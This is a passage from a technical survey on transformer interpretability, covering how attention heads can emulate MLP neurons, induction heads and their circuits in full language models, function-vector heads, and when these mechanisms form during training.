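The distinction between MLP and attention layers is partly a matter of description. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that an attention head can exactly implement an MLP neuron if the neuron's activation function is SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function.

The head can attend to only two places: its own position, with a score of 0, and a special bias token, with a score of −z. Here z is the neuron's input, which is a linear function of the residual stream. Softmax gives the head's own position the weight

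1/(1 + e^(−z)) = σ(z).

The value at the head's own position is z, and the value at the bias token is 0, so the head outputs zσ(z). For example, when z = 2, the head puts 88% of its attention on its own position and outputs 1.76. The head's output matrix then writes this number to the residual stream in the same direction as the neuron would.

Rescaled SiLU can also approximate other common activation functions. It matches GELU, which GPT-2 uses, to within about 0.02, and can approximate ReLU as closely as we like. An attention-only transformer can therefore match, exactly or closely, any transformer with MLP layers that use any of these functions.

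The conversion needs one head for every neuron. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 ordinary heads and would need another 49,152, each with an internal dimension of 1. That is about 500 times as many heads, although the MLP layer has only twice as many parameters as the attention layer. The new heads also need an unusual mask to stop them from attending elsewhere. Huben and Morris show how to build this mask into the model's weights, but this adds a dimension to the residual stream for every position and a constant of more than a billion to some attention scores. They acknowledge that such large terms would interfere with training.

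These artificial heads don't weaken Sanford and colleagues' limit, because they never move information between ordinary positions. Attention-only models like those Elhage and colleagues studied, with a dozen normal heads per layer, also have far too few heads to imitate a full set of MLP neurons.

Huben and Morris hoped that the conversion would let researchers apply methods for attention-only models to MLP layers. It does make the effects of ablations add up when the attention patterns are frozen, but the frozen calculation leaves out the neurons' nonlinear response. For the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) from the discussion of ablations, with both heads writing 1, the equivalent head puts almost all its attention on its own position, so freezing the attention patterns leaves the sum a + b − 1. Removing one head lowers this sum from 1 to 0, and removing both lowers it to −1, so the single effects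 add up to the joint effect. The real neuron would output 0 with both heads removed.

### In-context learning with no attention

Some networks learn from context without attention. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) compared transformers with plain MLPs and with MLP-Mixers, which alternate between MLPs that combine information across positions and MLPs that work within each position. They compared the networks by the total computation used in training.

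In the regression task, each context contains example inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, plus a new input whose output the network must predict. The rule changes with every context, so memorising it doesn't help. With enough computation, all three kinds of network came close to the best possible error, though the transformers did somewhat better with less.

With more than 26 examples in context, the plain MLP did no better than always guessing zero, while the Mixer stayed near the optimum and the transformer generally did too. Most of these experiments used contexts of a fixed length, but varying the number of regression examples gave the same results.

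The classification task, taken from Reddy, lets the network either copy a label from the context or recall it from training. With 2,048 classes and eight examples per context, all three kinds of network reached almost zero loss, and the plain MLP did slightly better than the transformer when computation was limited. All three switched from memorising to using the context as the number of classes grew. As computation increased, the plain MLPs' loss levelled off at the value for guessing between the two labels in the context, then fell towards zero. Singh and colleagues' attention-only model had a similar plateau during training, so a plateau followed by a sudden improvement isn't specific to induction heads.

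A plain MLP can solve these tasks because it receives the whole context as one long vector. It has separate weights for each position in that vector, so what it learns about an example at one position doesn't automatically apply at others. An attention head uses the same matrices at every position, so it can find a match anywhere in the text. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how these networks would compare with transformers at scale on real tasks.

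Each MLP layer in a transformer, however, takes input from only one position at a time, so it can do this kind of in-context learning only after attention has moved the relevant information to that position, as it did in Gibson and colleagues' model.

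## Induction in full language models

The attention-only account makes four claims that researchers can check in trained language models:

- An induction head finds its target through K-composition with a previous-token head.
- It copies the token that followed an earlier A, whatever A and B are.
- Induction heads supply most in-context learning.
- They form abruptly, early in training.

### How the heads find their target

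In the Q-composition variant that GPT-2 appears to use, an earlier head copies a position instead of a token. Suppose A is at position 3, B at position 4 and the second A at position 9.

1. At position 9, an earlier head attends to position 3 because the same token is there, and copies that position's vector, p₃, into the residual stream.
2. The induction head's query turns p₃ into a vector that matches the key containing p₄, so the head attends to B.

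The textbook circuit moves the identity of A forward one place on the key side, while this one moves a position forward one place on the query side. Both attend to B and copy it, so the repeated-random-token test doesn't distinguish them. Removing the previous-token heads would distinguish them, because only the textbook circuit depends on those heads.

This difference comes from the position encoding, not the MLP layers. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token's embedding, so any head can copy it, and an attention-only model with the same encoding could do the same. Pythia, Llama and Qwen2.5 use rotary encoding, which puts position only into the queries and keys, so this mechanism is probably less common in them.

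In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced the induction circuit in a 12-layer, 127-million-parameter Llama-type model with rotary position embeddings. When they removed its two previous-token heads, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. K-composition therefore also occurs in this model, but the circuit depends on the first layer as well, including its MLP.

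| Change to the first layer | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score | Loss when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP output removed | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention output removed | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

The average is the same at every position, so it carries no information about any token. The previous-token head needs it because of how rotary encoding works. The encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are otherwise constant, the score depends only on the distance back, Δ:

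s(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p).

Here θ_p is how far pair p rotates per position, and A_p and φ_p depend on the head's weights. Setting φ_p = θ_p makes every term peak at a distance of 1. One pair isn't enough. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per position, so its term is 1 at a distance of 1 but also 0.96 at a distance of 7. Adding pairs with other speeds removes this false peak. When Fittschen and colleagues removed the eight fastest pairs from the head's key, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

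The first MLP layer thus acts partly as a bias term, with 2,080 of its 2,688 neurons pushing in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models didn't need this, because they added position signals directly to the queries and keys. An attention-only model with rotary encoding would need a constant from another source, perhaps a component shared by all its embeddings.

The induction heads also read embeddings that the first MLP layer has processed, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain model. About half of one head's query came through that layer. But the head could match without it, since replacing the layer's output with its average slightly raised the head's matching score. Copying got worse, which suggests that the steps after matching use the processed embeddings more than matching does.

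Token identity also reaches the query through first-layer heads that attend to the current token, as in the scrubbed attention-only model.

To check that they had found the whole circuit, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the trained model into a randomly initialised one, gave it new embeddings and a new tokeniser, and trained it on 30 million words. Copying everything except the embeddings and output matrix lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 88.4 to 70.9, a gain of 0.22 nats. The table shows the share of that gain achieved by copying only some parts.

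| Parts copied | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| The first layer | 14% |
| The first layer and those six heads | 79% |
| The first layer and six random heads | 37% |

The six heads and the first layer are each nearly useless without the other. A circuit was then written by hand into random weights, using statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. The circuit included a first MLP layer that produces a constant. After the same training, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5, slightly better than the one that started from the full trained model.

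Building a working circuit is a more demanding test than removing one, because every necessary part has to be present. But this test covers only one small model, and a larger one may do the same job differently. On this evidence, the claim about K-composition applies to full language models with some changes. The two heads still work together, but they need support from the first layer, and GPT-2 has another way to find the target.

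### What the heads match on

In an attention-only model, the table W shows how strongly each current token matches each preceding token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar analysis to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, using features in place of tokens. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to be active on one recognisable kind of content, such as first names. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns these directions from the model's activations.

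If feature a has activation f_a at the query's position and feature b has activation g_b at the key's position, the attention score is

s = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b) + terms for biases and whatever the features miss,

where the u's are the features' directions. Rotary encoding complicates the formula, but researchers can still list the pairs of features that contribute most. The method works in models with MLP layers because it takes the features as given and doesn't ask how earlier layers computed them.

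One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally" next. An earlier head moves information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as the textbook circuit requires. But besides matching on the token "Aunt", the induction heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

Kamath and colleagues checked this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the most relevant heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads. Haiku then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads, which is a further sign of self-repair.

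Literal and abstract matching both occur in a similar prompt about Aunt Mary Sue. At the second "Mary", the query's "Mary" feature matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key. The query's "aunt or uncle" feature also matches the same feature in the key. The two matches each add to the score, and mixed pairs such as "Mary" with "aunt or uncle" contribute little.

The "previous-token" head in the Aunt Sally example attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" mainly because it matches a first name with a title that precedes names. The previous-token heads in Redwood's small attention-only models instead relied almost entirely on position. However, Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, and a head that matches names with titles in one prompt may do something else in another.

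In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in the same model across a broad range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. One head matches rhymes. When one line of a poem ends in "dream" and a later one ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The literal rule can't explain this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The largest contribution to the attention score pairs an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound.

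After finding its target, the head copies the line break just as a literal induction head would, so the looseness is in the QK circuit, not the OV circuit. Other heads match opposites, words across languages, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

This partly supports a guess by Olsson and colleagues that large models complete A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. The rhyming head requires only that A* resemble A.

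K-composition also appears in heads that don't do induction. Luger and colleagues describe one that attends from a country's name to positions in the text that don't belong with it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written Zambian features at that position. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Unlike an induction head, this head uses the earlier head's output to attend to mismatches rather than matches.

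MLP layers probably help compute many of these features, but none of these experiments removed the MLP layers to test this. Some loose matching could come from embeddings alone, since small attention-only models treat similar tokens somewhat alike.

### Choosing between several successors

If an induction head attends equally to every token that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, its attention doesn't identify which successor fits the current context. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this on sequences built from short chunks, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token c leads to a in the first chunk and to b in the second, so predicting the next token requires identifying the current chunk. A harder version of the task arranges the chunks into longer patterns.

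All three Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the sequences from context. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend mainly to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers kept attending to every successor.

The same contrast appeared with an English prompt that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge. The prompt then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". A later head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally.

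To find out how the later heads select the right chunk, Saanum and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model and removed a head that always attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it attended hardly more to those in the right chunk than to the others.

The textbook account predicts that the head would lose track of the successors as well. Another previous-token head may have supplied the basic match, while the removed one supplied the wider context. A chain of such heads could supply that context, because each passes forward what an earlier one has gathered. Saanum and colleagues also found a head that attends to several preceding tokens at once. The larger models therefore seem to extend the multi-token matching found in the scrubbed attention-only model.

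### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In their 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues described three heads that pass the induction test but also perform more abstract tasks.

| What the head also does | Layer | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats ordinary text word for word | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Finds the matching word in a translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
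| Matches lines of the same type | 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third head worked on made-up lines in which, for example, a month followed by an animal has one label and a colour followed by a fruit has another. It tended to attend to the labels of earlier lines of the same type. These examples show that a head that meets a definition based on literal copying can also match abstract patterns. Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate the three heads, so the examples don't show how much the model depends on any of them.

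Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models mostly use different heads for literal copying and for copying by meaning. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Pythia, four public models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

Their test for meaning used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt was a list of random tokens followed by the word, then the same list again followed by only the word's first token, "w". They then replaced the first copy of the list and word with other tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They restored one head's original output at the last random token before the final "w" and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens later.

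A head that copies only the next token would help predict "w" but not "ax". If a head raises the probability of "ax", it is probably carrying information about the whole word. In a control test with random tokens in place of a word, even the best heads raised the probability of the second token by at most a third as much as with words.

The heads that score highest on this test attend to the last token of the word, whereas heads that copy single tokens attend to the first. For example, Llama-2 splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it repeats a passage and is about to write this word, the highest-scoring heads attend to "ane" and the token-copying heads attend to "window". The two sets of heads hardly overlap.

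Feucht and colleagues then ablated each set of heads while the model copied or translated lists of ten words. Removing the meaning-level heads reduced Llama-2's accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect verbatim copying. Removing the token-level heads made it unable to copy lists of random tokens, although it could still translate. The model could still copy English words after either ablation because either kind of head can copy them. The separation was weaker for single-token words and less clear in Pythia when they removed the token-level heads.

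With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2 paraphrased a passage it was supposed to repeat, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

The rule "copy whatever followed A" therefore still describes the token-level heads, but it is too narrow for the meaning-level ones. The repeated-random-token test can also give a low score to a head that is important in ordinary text, because a random sequence has no words with meanings to copy. In Llama-2, even the highest-scoring meaning-level heads scored only about 0.2 on such sequences.

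A meaning-level head attends to the end of a word because earlier layers have assembled information about the whole word there. This probably happens in MLP layers, since the meaning of "waxwing" isn't the sum of the meanings of its pieces. But without similar tests on attention-only language models, it's uncertain whether such heads need MLP layers.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score compares token losses, but many other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model answers a new case after seeing a few worked examples of the task in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose their measure because they considered it more general, and they expected it to track few-shot performance on average.

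Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that the two measures depend on different heads. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts for the same task. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score.

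In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, so removing one group could also damage the other function. Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

With this correction, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap grew with model size. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as the models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either group affected this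 measure little more than removing random heads.

The result for the smallest models is surprising, since induction heads supplied almost all of the in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models. The correction may be part of the reason, because it spares any head that does both jobs and so can understate the contribution of induction. Removing random heads is also a demanding comparison in a small model, where many heads may matter.

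Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. The second was a grown model, which started with four layers and reached 36 by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third was a looped model, which applies one block of layers twice and so has fewer parameters.

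All three models showed the split that Yin and Steinhardt found. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

They also measured how removing the heads affected the loss at each position in the text. Removing induction heads raised the loss more for later tokens. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early on, and the effect then mostly levelled off. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens, although removing them changed the in-context learning score less.

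Both findings can be true because the score is the difference between the losses at two token positions. For example, removing function-vector heads might raise the loss by 0.30 nats at the 50th token and 0.32 at the 500th, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.20. The function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but removing them changes the score by only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the induction heads. The score therefore mainly reflects heads whose usefulness grows with context, and it can understate the importance of heads that help throughout.

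Some tasks do depend on induction heads. When Saanum and colleagues removed all of them from the Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance on the chunk sequences. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. The sequences used random tokens, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge of language. However, setting the heads' outputs to zero may also have disrupted later layers. The 3-billion-parameter model may have had other heads that could partly replace the induction heads.

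Ordinary text also offers many chances to use induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the loss wherever copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens gives the right answer. The method ignored the loss on 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens (32%). Many of these pairs are probably common ones such as "of the", which a model can also predict from global bigram statistics, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the role of literal induction than to a measurement of it.

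The evidence supports the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in language models of this size. The stronger claim that they account for most of it does not hold for few-shot learning. It remains unproven for in-context learning measured by token loss, because induction heads can contribute more than another group of heads without contributing most of the total.

### When the heads form

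Public models with early checkpoints support the claim that induction heads form early in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked heads through the training of the Pythia models. In most model sizes, induction heads emerged soon after the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. The exact time is uncertain because the nearby checkpoints are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

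For Pythia's batch size and context length, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that the score begins to rise after about 0.8 billion tokens, which should be somewhat before the heads are easy to see. They point out that the OLMo models can't settle the question because their first checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time the heads have probably formed.

Fittschen and colleagues' model provides a separate check of the formula. It trained on much smaller batches, for which the formula gives about 39 million tokens. Without any earlier training, the model formed its induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 and 42 million tokens. This result is encouraging because the formula was fitted to GPT-2-style and Pythia models, and this is a small Llama-type model. However, the formula doesn't account for differences in training data.

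The data also determine whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with MLP layers on artificial text and varied two quantities. The frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A which some other token B followed. The reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed when the reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

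B has to follow again about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens repeat in this way, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. A few reliable repetitions can therefore help more than many unreliable ones. In natural text, heads failed to form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, probably because such short passages contain few repeated pairs.

In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

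Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Induction may therefore help models learn the more abstract mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar change in OLMo-2, where some of the best meaning-level heads had first copied single tokens, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

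Induction heads can also persist when the model around them changes. Kapl and colleagues traced ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads to two heads in the original four-layer model. The copies kept doing induction even though training modified them after each duplication. This may help explain why the grown model relies on induction heads more than the ordinary one does.

The claim about timing therefore transfers to full language models, but only for the literal induction heads. Looking only at the phase change would miss much of the later development of in-context learning.

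### One task, different circuits

Tigges and colleagues studied the circuit that Pythia models use for the Mary and John task. It includes induction heads, heads that copy the right name, and heads that suppress the wrong one. They found that the heads in each role sometimes changed during training, but the overall method stayed the same and was similar in models of different sizes.

A small attention-only model can solve a version of the indirect object identification task in a different way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained models only on short sequences of names, such as John, Mary, John, a marker and then Mary. One layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. At the marker, one head raises the logits of both names, while the other raises the correct name's logit and lowers the wrong name's. If each contribution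 has a size of 1, they add up to 2 for the correct name and 0 for the wrong one.

GPT-2 small reaches the same answer by passing information through several groups of heads in different layers. The one-layer model can't contain an induction circuit.

A version with two layers and one head per layer did combine its layers, but mostly not through K-composition. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the values and only 27% for the keys.

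Unlike GPT-2, these models have no MLP layers, but they were also trained on only 60 different sequences, with the two names always in the same few places. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary text, where names can appear anywhere and the same heads have many other uses. The narrow training is enough to explain the simpler circuit, so this comparison doesn't show that MLP layers change how a model solves the task. An attention-only model trained on the same text as GPT-2 would be a fairer comparison.
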